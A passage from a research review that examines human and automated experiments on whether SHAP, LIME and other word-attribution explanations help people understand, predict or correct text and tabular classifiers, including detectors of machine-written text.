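In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a simulated classifier of line graphs, and varied how correct the explanations were. The explanations highlighted 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the region that determined the label. Participants were less accurate at 70 percent than at 100, but accuracy did not fall further at 55, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even at 100 percent, only some participants did well above chance. Ratings matched performance only among people who saw fully correct explanations. The task differs from reading text, but the results offer one reason why SHAP's better scores in the automated tests brought so little benefit. They also give a reason to distrust ratings in practice, where nobody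 knows whether an explanation is fully correct.

Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these combinations of detectors and explanations to untrained users. They recommend SHAP to researchers who inspect models or datasets, noting that these researchers know the model and can look at many explanations. Such researchers should still check how the detector handles masked text.

### Later work on explaining detectors

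Developers continue to offer attributions to the public. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) presents highlighted tokens as additional evidence for teachers who review suspicious student work. Evaluations often don't measure users' performance. For *NotAI.AI* (2026), two automatic judges rated 94.5 to 98.6 percent of the written explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone make better decisions. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025), 13 people preferred the new explanations to attributions in 69 percent of 52 comparisons. Given LIME's results, such preferences are weak evidence of usefulness.

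A more demanding experiment asked people to spot a detector's mistakes. Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *ExaGPT*, showed four people with a background in language processing a detector's verdict and the evidence for it, and asked whether the verdict was correct. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would give 50 percent. One detector was a version of RoBERTa with a SHAP plot. The others had evidence of different kinds:

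| Evidence shown | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| SHAP plot | 47.9% |
| Colours for how predictable each word was to a language model | 57.3% |
| Passages that also appear in a language model's continuations of the text | 53.1% |
| Similar passages from known human and machine texts | 61.5% |

With SHAP, people were no better than chance at recognising wrong verdicts. This experiment tested whether people's trust was well placed, which the COVID-19 experiment did not, and the result is poor for SHAP. However, each percentage is based on only 96 judgements by the same four people. The 13.6-point gap between SHAP and the similar passages has a p-value of about .06 even if all judgements are independent. Each kind of evidence also came with its own detector, and some detectors' mistakes may be easier to spot than others'. Koike and colleagues did not include a condition in which people saw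 only the verdict.

Similar passages may help because readers can compare them directly with the text, whereas they cannot check whether a coloured word indicates machine writing. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) has a related aim. Its detector describes specific evidence in words so that users can check it and perhaps learn to recognise machine-written text themselves.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found in a much larger experiment that explanations in words can also fail. In it, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements about whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Leading language models gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict. The models themselves were good at the task, but the volunteers were right only 51.3 percent of the time. They recognised 61.2 percent of the human texts and 41.2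 percent of the AI texts.

Shu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict how people would answer after reading a text and a hint. They used its predictions to reward another language model for hints that would lead people to the right answer. In a new experiment, people who saw these hints were right 63.7 percent of the time, 8 to 12 percentage points more than people who saw hints from models trained in other ways. The training rewarded correct decisions and did not require the hints to describe how any detector works. A hint could therefore steer readers towards the right label, much like the misleading highlights Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, without helping them predict what a detector will do.

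## Experiments with other kinds of word highlights

People can predict a classifier's output correctly and still learn nothing about the classifier if the highlighted words reveal the answer. Someone who sees "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted in a film review will guess that the classifier called it positive, but this will not help them predict its output for the next review. Two experiments that did not use SHAP avoided this problem, and their designs would also work for testing SHAP. People predicted a classifier's output in the first experiment, and in the second they also tried to change it.

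### Highlights that give away the answer

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), crowdworkers saw film reviews with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed whether a small neural network had labelled each review positive or negative. They were right 52 percent of the time when the highlighted words were random, and 85 percent of the time when LIME used 5,000 altered copies of the review to choose the words that most supported the network's label. The difference was larger for positive reviews that the network had labelled negative. With ten words highlighted, accuracy on those reviews was 36 percent with random words and 75 percent with LIME's.

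The highlights clearly gave people some information, but only about the text on the screen. In practice, software usually displays the prediction next to the explanation, so nobody needs to guess it. Workers also did badly when the highlighted words had no obvious meaning. In one review that the network wrongly labelled positive, the highlights included "quentin" and "clint". The training data had linked these names to praise, which a developer would have wanted to discover, but most workers guessed "negative".

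*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme form of such leakage, in which a system produces a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. Readers who learned this code could predict every label without any real explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tries to correct for leakage afterwards. It checks whether a language model can guess the label from the explanation alone, measures the benefit of explanations separately for texts with and without leakage, and averages the two results. By this test, explanations written by people revealed the label for about 85 percent of the texts in one collection and 97 percent in another. Half of the final score for the second collection would therefore depend on about 3 percent of its texts. A simpler solution is to withhold explanations of the texts whose labels people have to predict.

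### Hase and Bansal's two tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with sentences from film reviews, and others worked with personal records that a neural network used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten people took part twice, with different data and a different explanation method the second time.

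The forward simulation test had the four phases that the detector experiment later copied. Participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They could not look back at the examples while predicting, and they saw explanations only for the examples.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants predicted the classifier's output for an edited input twice, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input. Participants already knew the original output, so the explanation could not simply give away the answer. Software edited the reviews by replacing up to five words with related ones. Half of the edits changed the classifier's output, so participants could not do well by always predicting that it would stay the same.

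Hase and Bansal compared five methods. LIME listed five words or fields with their numerical weights, plus a baseline and a total, without colours. Anchor gave an if-then rule. The Decision Boundary method showed a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. The Prototype method gave a similar training example and the words that mattered most for the similarity. It works only with its own neural network, so its users were predicting the outputs of a different classifier from everyone else. The Composite method combined the other four.

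The table shows how accuracy changed in both tests, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals. Without explanations, participants were right on 62.7 percent of reviews and 70.7 percent of records.

| | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
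| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME with personal records was the only combination whose interval excluded zero. Its p-value was .014, which would not meet the threshold of .005 set by a strict correction for ten comparisons. LIME's estimates for records and reviews differ by about 10 points, but a rough calculation from the intervals gives p = .12 for that difference, so the table doesn't prove that LIME works better for records. With only about four people per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement for reviews.

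Still, LIME plausibly helps more with records, because every record has the same fields. Someone who learns that more education raises the predicted income can apply this to the next person. A film review may share few important words with the 16 examples, and some participants struggled to remember what they had learned from those.

Hase and Bansal also analyzed the forward and counterfactual tests separately, combining the results for reviews and records. Only the Prototype method in the counterfactual test showed a significant gain (9.5 ± 8.6 points). LIME's gains were 5.7 ± 9.1 points in the forward test and 5.3 ± 10.6 points in the counterfactual test.

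One failure shows why the effects of edits are difficult to predict. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME's five highlighted words included the three that the edit replaced, but each of these had a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. Nothing in the explanation suggested that replacing them would reverse the prediction, and only 7 of 13 answers across the methods were right. SHAP's baseline would have been the output for a fully masked sentence, so it might have given the words larger values. But a SHAP value is an average over many coalitions, so even a large one would not have shown participants what this edit would do.

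Inaccurate explanations cannot be the only reason for such failures. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, used a simple classifier that combines fixed sentiment scores for words, so they could display exactly how much each word counted. Participants studied 20 short restaurant reviews, half of which the classifier had got wrong, then predicted its output for new sentences. Each of six groups of 25 saw no explanation, a heatmap or a bar chart, with or without a box for trying their own sentences. Neither the explanations nor the box significantly affected the number of correct predictions, but people felt the classifier was more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts (p = .010). The displays did not show whether a word counted for or against a positive label, and colours that showed this might have been more useful.

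Researchers still use the counterfactual test. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers and found that the explanations did help people predict the models' answers to altered questions.

### Editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, argued that a few examples may teach people how some words affect a classifier's output without enabling them to predict that output, which depends on how all the words combine. They therefore also asked participants to edit texts. The texts were hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake, which people can tell apart only about 60 percent of the time. A BERT classifier was right 89.8 percent of the time and a logistic regression 87.8 percent.

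The 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, each spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each training review, they guessed the classifier's label and then saw the label, its confidence and, except in the control groups, highlighted words. They had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label and, if possible, reverse the label. The output and the highlights changed as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the hotel.

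A test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's experiment. On the test reviews, they could still edit the text and watch the classifier respond, but they no longer saw highlights. The control groups had the same live access, and participants saw the output for about 225 different texts on average. The highlights could therefore help only by showing participants something they could not discover by trial and error.

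For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw them from integrated gradients. For two more groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student matched BERT's label on 88.2 percent of them. One of these groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights, and the other saw the same highlights plus a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class.

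| Explanation of BERT | Labels reversed in training | Labels reversed in test | Average drop in confidence in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Student's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Student's weights and cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

LIME did not help at either stage. Integrated gradients helped people while they could see the highlights, but not afterwards. Only the group with the cue words did clearly better than the control group in the test. After adjusting for the different sets of reviews that participants saw, Arora and colleagues estimate that this group reversed 18.7 percentage points more labels (95 percent confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6) and lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more (8.7 to 19.9). For the student's highlights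 alone, the estimates were 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4) and 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7), significant only at the lenient threshold of .1.

LIME failed even though people used its highlights. In the LIME group, 67 percent of the first substitutions changed one of the top 20 percent of highlighted words, compared with 51 percent with integrated gradients and 47 percent with the student's weights. But edits to the words that LIME highlighted did less to lower BERT's confidence.

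None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses about the label. The control group for BERT guessed correctly 57.1 percent of the time, and the other groups ranged from 55.7 to 60.5 percent. The editing task was therefore better at revealing differences between explanations, but it measures something narrower, because a person can lower BERT's confidence by inserting a word from a list without knowing why it works.

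The results for logistic regression were weaker, although participants saw the model's own weights instead of an imitation. In training, they reversed 36.7 percent of its labels, compared with 8.2 percent in the control group. In the test, they lowered its confidence by only 2.9 points more than the control group did (−0.2 to 6.0). Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at .05 in their text but only at .1 in their table. The interval includes zero, which supports the table.

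### Why general word weights may teach more

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the whole model. LIME's highlights are local. LIME may give the same word different weights in different reviews, because BERT responds to context and because LIME's own calculation varies. The student model's weights are global, even when they appear as highlights in a single review, because each word has the same weight in every review. Participants who see a word several times can therefore learn one simple rule about it.

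A global list can also suggest words to add, whereas local highlights can mark only words already in the text. Participants used this advantage in the test, where 18 percent of their insertions contained a cue word. The student's weights also summarise BERT's labels for thousands of reviews, while someone who sees 20 local explanations has to infer the general pattern from them.

The experiment cannot separate these reasons. The group with the list received more information than the others, and crowdworkers could have written down 40 words. No group saw a list made by averaging LIME's weights or SHAP values over many reviews. Such a list might have worked as well, in which case the problem with local methods would be that people see too few of their results.

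Other research gives mixed support for global explanations. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) trained people to recognise fake hotel reviews with tutorials, some of which included general rules, such as that fake reviews tend to mention husbands, business or vacations. People performed similarly whichever type of tutorial they had. *Best of both worlds* (2021) asked people to predict whether a classifier would detect a zebra in an image. They were right 69 percent of the time without explanations, 65 percent with global ones, and 82 percent with both global and local ones. But each image came with its own local explanation, which may have given away the answer.

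### Explanations for different purposes

In a simulation test, an explanation that gives away the label spoils the result. If the purpose is to justify a prediction to someone, however, the explanation should make the label obvious. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, therefore designed a separate task for each of three purposes:

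- To test whether explanations reveal a model's behaviour, participants saw highlights from a good and a poor classifier that had given a text the same label, and chose the more reasonable classifier.
- To test whether explanations justify predictions, participants saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the label.
- To test whether explanations help people investigate uncertain predictions, participants saw the evidence for and against a label and its probability, but not the text, and guessed the true label.

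Crowdworkers judged product reviews, while scientific abstracts were judged mainly by people with degrees in related subjects. Nine methods were compared, including LIME and two random baselines but not SHAP. A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a less confident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5.

| Purpose | LIME, reviews | LIME, abstracts | Random words, reviews | Random words, abstracts |
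|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal behaviour | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Justify predictions | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Investigate uncertain predictions | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

LIME was the best method for justifying predictions but nearly useless for the other two purposes. No method exposed the poor classifier well. The highest scores were 0.07 for reviews and 0.12 for abstracts, even though the classifiers differed substantially in quality. A company could therefore use LIME to give convincing reasons for a classifier's decisions without helping anyone notice that the classifier was bad.

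The third task was unusually hard because participants could not read the text. One reviewer complained that the handles of a kitchen tool "didn't fit comfortably in my hand", and LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive label. A person who saw the whole sentence would have noticed the mistake. Methods often did better when they showed short phrases instead of single words.

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, included SHAP in their automated tests but did not show its explanations to people. The tests used a film-review classifier based on word counts. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, SHAP took about 40 seconds per explanation, compared with one second for LIME. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available.

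The 42 participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations. The explanations came from LIME, Anchors, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The last two were simple models that imitated the classifier and gave global explanations. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that Anchors were the most useful because they shortened response times most, but they do not report whether people's answers were right. Each person classified only one review with each method.

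Participants' opinions did not match the response times. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction averaged 3.04 for logistic regression and 2.96 for the decision tree, but 2.62 for Anchors and 2.55 for LIME. When asked which explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 people chose logistic regression and one chose Anchors. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the global explanations matched common sense better, which would make them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. In Naveed and colleagues' study of fake product reviews, most participants also disliked word highlights, although a few found them convenient for quick reading.

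### How far the results apply to SHAP

SHAP can use the same display as LIME or integrated gradients, so problems with the design of experiments on those methods also apply to SHAP. SHAP values can reveal a label just as LIME weights can, and people may forget what they learned from either. But SHAP computes different numbers, and whether it would have led participants to better edits depends on how often it selects different words.

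*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six methods on a DistilBERT classifier that judged how two sentences were related. SHAP's tree-based explainer and LIME agreed on the most important words more than any other pair. Integrated gradients was in the group with the least agreement. This suggests that LIME's failure with BERT is a better guide to how SHAP would perform than the results for integrated gradients.

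Two other comparisons showed less agreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 between word rankings from Kernel SHAP and those from other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions at random, so some of this disagreement may be sampling error that the tree-based explainer would avoid. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME, two gradient-based methods and their SHAP variants. The average rank correlation was 0.11 for DistilBERT and 0.43 for an older type of neural network. A result for LIME may therefore be a reasonable guide to SHAP with one classifier but not with another.

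The results apply best to SHAP when the classifier gives each word a fixed weight. SHAP values for a logistic regression follow its weights, so a SHAP display would have looked much like the one Arora and colleagues showed for their linear model. If the classifier in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues simply adds its word scores, each score is also the word's exact Shapley value when software hides words by deleting them. Participants would then have seen the sizes of exact Shapley values, without their signs, and still not have predicted the classifier's output significantly better.

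For transformers, there is no substitute for testing SHAP itself. In the detector experiment, people's accuracy fell with LIME but not with SHAP.

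## Experiments with SHAP charts for tabular data

Researchers have also tested how people respond to SHAP explanations of models that use tabular data, such as census records or loan applications. A table has a limited number of columns that mean the same thing in every row, and participants usually see the SHAP values as a chart or as shaded cells. These experiments therefore avoid some complications of text, but their results do not always apply to text classifiers.

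### Agreement with intuition

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the output of two simple models. The first model gave a sickness score of 5 for either fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. Thirty people divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second problem, three men earned a dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men had 5, 4 and 0 right answers, and 52 people divided the $5 among the three men.

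Fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes after the cough, so its SHAP value is the average, 1. The cough's value is also 1. The men's values are 3, 2 and 0, because the first two share the four dollars that either could have earned alone, and the better of the two also gets the fifth dollar. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks.

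The reported results include only the most common answer to each problem, so it is unclear how many people gave it. The second problem is more demanding than the sickness score, which is a weak test because its two symptoms are interchangeable and anyone who splits the score evenly will match SHAP.

The experiment suggests that Shapley's way of sharing credit seems fair to people, but even perfect agreement would not show that SHAP helps them understand a model. The participants already knew the rule when they produced their explanations, whereas SHAP users have to work out the rule from the explanation. For example, someone who saw a sickness score of 2 with +1 for each symptom would probably expect the score to fall without the cough, but it would rise to 5. The experiment would also be hard to repeat with a transformer, because nobody could tell participants the rule it uses to classify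 a review.

### Judging a model's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alarms, as fraud investigators and moderators must. Participants saw cases that a model had labelled positive and decided whether each label was right. Unlike the control group in the COVID-19 experiment, they always saw the model's probability for the case and its average probability.

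In the first experiment, a model had classified people as earning over $50,000, and 102 students on an introductory machine-learning course judged whether it was right. They saw five facts about each person and judged ten cases, first without and then with a SHAP chart. Their accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP and 61 percent with it (p = .346). An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, indicated that the true difference was less than five percentage points in either direction.

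The published test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 3.5. The experiment with detectors of machine-written text could not rule out a gain of 8 points, so this is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference. However, participants had already answered before they saw the SHAP values, and some may have been reluctant to change their answers.

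Students also reported about the same mental effort with and without SHAP. But before making this comparison, Weerts and colleagues removed the two SHAP cases that had required the least effort, which could have hidden a benefit. However, those cases may have been easier regardless of SHAP, since the students rated different cases in the two conditions.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP. The model used 13 facts about pupils to predict whether they would pass mathematics. Each participant judged one set of cases with SHAP and another without, and half of the participants had the sets swapped. The estimated effect of SHAP on the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from −0.71 to 0.96. For someone who is right 60 percent of the time without SHAP, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 42 to 80 percent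 with it. This experiment alone therefore cannot rule out either a large benefit or serious harm.

Weerts and colleagues also examined whether it mattered if SHAP agreed with intuition. Beforehand, 20 other students had indicated which facts should raise or lower the model's prediction, and the researchers measured how well the SHAP values matched their answers. The coefficient for this agreement was −7.17 (95 percent interval −13.47 to −0.87, p = .026). The paper describes it as not statistically different from zero, although the interval excludes zero. The result misses only the stricter threshold of .005, which the researchers had adopted because they ran several tests.

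The negative estimate means that people judged cases less accurately when the SHAP values were more intuitive. The chart is probably not the reason, because the estimate was similar without it. False alarms may be harder to recognise when the facts seem to support the prediction. With only 14 cases, though, one or two unusual ones could have produced the result.

SHAP did change the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who did not. In written reports on the first experiment, students said they took an intuitive explanation as a sign that the model was right and trusted its probability less when the explanation seemed odd. Judging a prediction by how plausible its explanation seems fails when a wrong prediction comes with sensible-looking reasons.

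SHAP may be more useful for long texts than for small tables. A person can read five or 13 facts in a few seconds, but in a long text, highlights could lead a moderator to a passage they would otherwise miss. Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save time when there were many features, but their timing data did not meet the assumptions of their statistical test. They also cite a 2014 experiment in which explanations of this kind helped people predict a model's output, which is a different task from recognising its mistakes.

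### From single explanations to the whole model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who use SHAP values to work out how a model behaves in general overestimate how well they understand it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people often think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

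Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 crowdworkers took part on their own. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells raised the risk above the average of 32 percent, and blue cells lowered it. Participants could load more requests or invent one and see the model's prediction. They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions and saw how well they had done. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

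| Average rating after | Supervised | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| seeing only the predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average and the crowdworkers 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. All participants had seen SHAP values before the test, so they might have learned as much from the loan requests and predictions alone.

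SHAP may not be the main cause of the illusion. The crowdworkers rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values, and this rose by only 0.42 after they explored the values. Their ratings fell only after they learned that they had got two thirds of the test wrong, which would make most people think less of their understanding. The supervised group's ratings are better evidence for the illusion because they fell earlier, when participants tried to put their understanding into words.

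Chromik and colleagues also asked six of the supervised participants to think aloud. One decided that credit history always affected the prediction in the same way, then loaded more requests and found one that contradicted this. Others assumed that a higher value would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. A table makes such exceptions fairly easy to find, because readers can compare the shades within a column. People reading film reviews cannot do this, so they could keep a wrong theory for longer. Chromik and colleagues say they are unsure whether their results apply to language data.

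Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023). Of their 46 participants, who all had experience in machine learning or data science, 22 saw SHAP charts and 24 saw LIME charts. A neural network used five features to sort homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This precaution is hardly possible with text, because readers need to see the words and already have opinions about what they mean.

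Participants first studied three predictions with explanations, then answered questions about how the features affected two new predictions. One was a high-confidence prediction, and the other was close to the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class. Later, participants predicted the model's output for two homes the model had misclassified. They tried again after seeing explanations of other misclassified homes and of similar homes in different classes.

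| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score, confident prediction | 8.18 | 5.42 |
| Comprehension score, near the boundary | 5.55 | 6.00 |
| Model's output predicted correctly, first attempt | 15 of 44 | 20 of 48 |
| Model's output predicted correctly, second attempt | 23 of 44 | 31 of 48 |

SHAP's comprehension score fell significantly near the boundary, but only to about the same level as LIME's, and the overall difference between the methods was not significant. Each condition also used only one home, so the second home's questions may have been harder for some other reason. If the pattern is general, SHAP is least clear for a classifier's uncertain predictions, which are the ones a person is most likely to review. Similarly, most clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview but wanted "what if" examples for predictions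 that seemed uncertain.

On their first attempt at predicting the model's output, people with SHAP did about as well as random guessing among the three classes. They did better on the second attempt, which suggests that people learn more when they see where a model goes wrong. But they answered the same questions about the same homes both times, and no group repeated the task without the extra examples. The extra examples may also have made people suspect that the model had misclassified the test homes. Developers could try the same approach with text by showing a misclassified review beside a similar one that the classifier got right.

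Some participants misread the SHAP charts because each chart had its own scale. Even when all the contributions were small, the bars were long, and people mistook them for large effects. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. SHAP's coloured text has the same problem when each text is plotted separately.

### What specialists make of the charts

People who know how to build models can still misread SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data and charts explaining it. Five had SHAP charts. The other six had charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be plotted directly.

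The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and the charts showed this. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One SHAP user compared the averages in the data with the chart, saw that they agreed and concluded that nothing was wrong. The chart was faithful to the model, but it agreed with the averages because both reflected the same faulty data.

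Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those shown SHAP charts answered fewer questions about the charts correctly than those shown GAM charts, and found the task more demanding. Only 5.6 percent of all participants accurately described what the score axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These results combine participants from both groups, so the share for SHAP alone is unknown.

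Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made them less confident in the model, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable or that the model was ready for use. In a film review, a similar swap might be easier to notice, because readers would wonder why "the" was dark and "wonderful" was pale. But Lai and Tan showed with random highlights that arbitrary colours can influence people too. Coloured text has no axis to misread, although users still need to know what the shades measure.

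More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This is encouraging for properly trained developers, but it is little evidence about occasional users. In a hospital trial, *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations, and those who engaged with them more tended to be more satisfied. Nobody tested whether the nurses interpreted them correctly.

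Lawyers have a different reason to care about explanations, because a customer may need one to challenge a decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, legal experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of rejected loan applications. Nine experts completed the questionnaire, and eight of them saw SHAP charts for individual decisions. The researchers also held six interviews. One expert found the SHAP chart "too difficult for me", and two thought such charts could mislead. Several wanted text as well as charts, as did the laypeople in the study by Dwiyanti and colleagues.

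The experts were divided on whether SHAP would help a customer contest a decision, but most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Some asked for a justification, meaning the reasons why the bank was entitled to decide as it did. SHAP values cannot supply this because they only describe how the inputs affected the model's score. The study included too few experts to show how common these views are among lawyers. Complaints about confusing plots may not apply to coloured text, but the lack of a justification does. Someone whose comment was deleted might see which words raised its toxicity score and still not know which rule it broke.

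## Language models in place of human participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most of them are small. Some researchers now give the explanations to a language model instead and measure how well it predicts the classifier's output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 variants of such a test for about $7. These tests are useful only if their results depend on the explanations and hold for people, and so far there is little evidence of either.

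### How the test works

Researchers call this kind of test automated simulatability, and the language model that takes the participant's place is the simulator. ConSim was designed for explanations that describe patterns inside a classifier with lists of typical words, called concepts. A partly different team, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, extended it to attributions. For these, the procedure is as follows:

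1. The researchers choose 40 texts, half of which the classifier got wrong.
2. The simulator receives a description of the task, the names of the classes, and 20 of the texts with the classifier's predictions and the attributions.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for the other 20 texts. It gets no attributions for these, because they could give away the answer.
4. The researchers repeat the test with the same texts and predictions but without any attributions.
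5. They subtract the second score from the first. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's output.

This resembles the human tests of forward simulation, except that practice cannot explain a gain, because a simulator starts each run afresh.

Poché and colleagues used six collections of texts, including film reviews, news and short biographies, and drew 50 sets of 40 texts for each task. With one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, they compared ten attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. LIME came first, but it led each of the others by an average of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant.

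They then tested four simulators with LIME attributions and with none. LIME made Qwen's predictions slightly but significantly better and Llama-3.1-8B's significantly worse, and it made no significant difference to those of Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4. In the experiment with detectors of machine-written text, LIME made people less accurate and SHAP did not. The two experiments used different classifiers and versions of SHAP, so their results do not contradict each other, but they give no evidence that simulators and people respond to these methods in the same way.

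### Predicting without the explanation

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves and hardly used the explanations. Simulators given only the task description and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several collections. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's tests with people, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator had to reproduce at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Presumably some texts mislead both models in the same way, or have doubtful labels.

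Adding examples and explanations to the prompt changed few answers. The simulators gave the same answer for 77 to 90 percent of the texts under any two versions of the prompt, including the one with no examples. On one collection of film reviews, they matched the true label more than 90 percent of the time when given only the class names. But whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time, about what we would expect if they ignored the classifier.

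The content of the explanations also mattered surprisingly little. For a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that class, while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted for it. The average score on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons was 0.712 with both methods. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree generally lowered the scores.

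Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the explanations went unused, since the explanations may have contained little useful information. The benefit was clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning step by step, so stronger models might benefit more from the same explanations.

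### Hiding the names of the classes

ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator could not answer "surgeon" from its own knowledge. In the original ConSim experiments, explanations made no detectable difference to the scores when the simulator saw the real class names, but clearly improved them when the names were hidden.

Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately useless explanation that only names the predicted class. With real class names, its score was within 0.2 percentage points of the score with no explanation, and the difference was not significant. When the names were hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best genuine method. The explanation had revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to classifying the texts itself.

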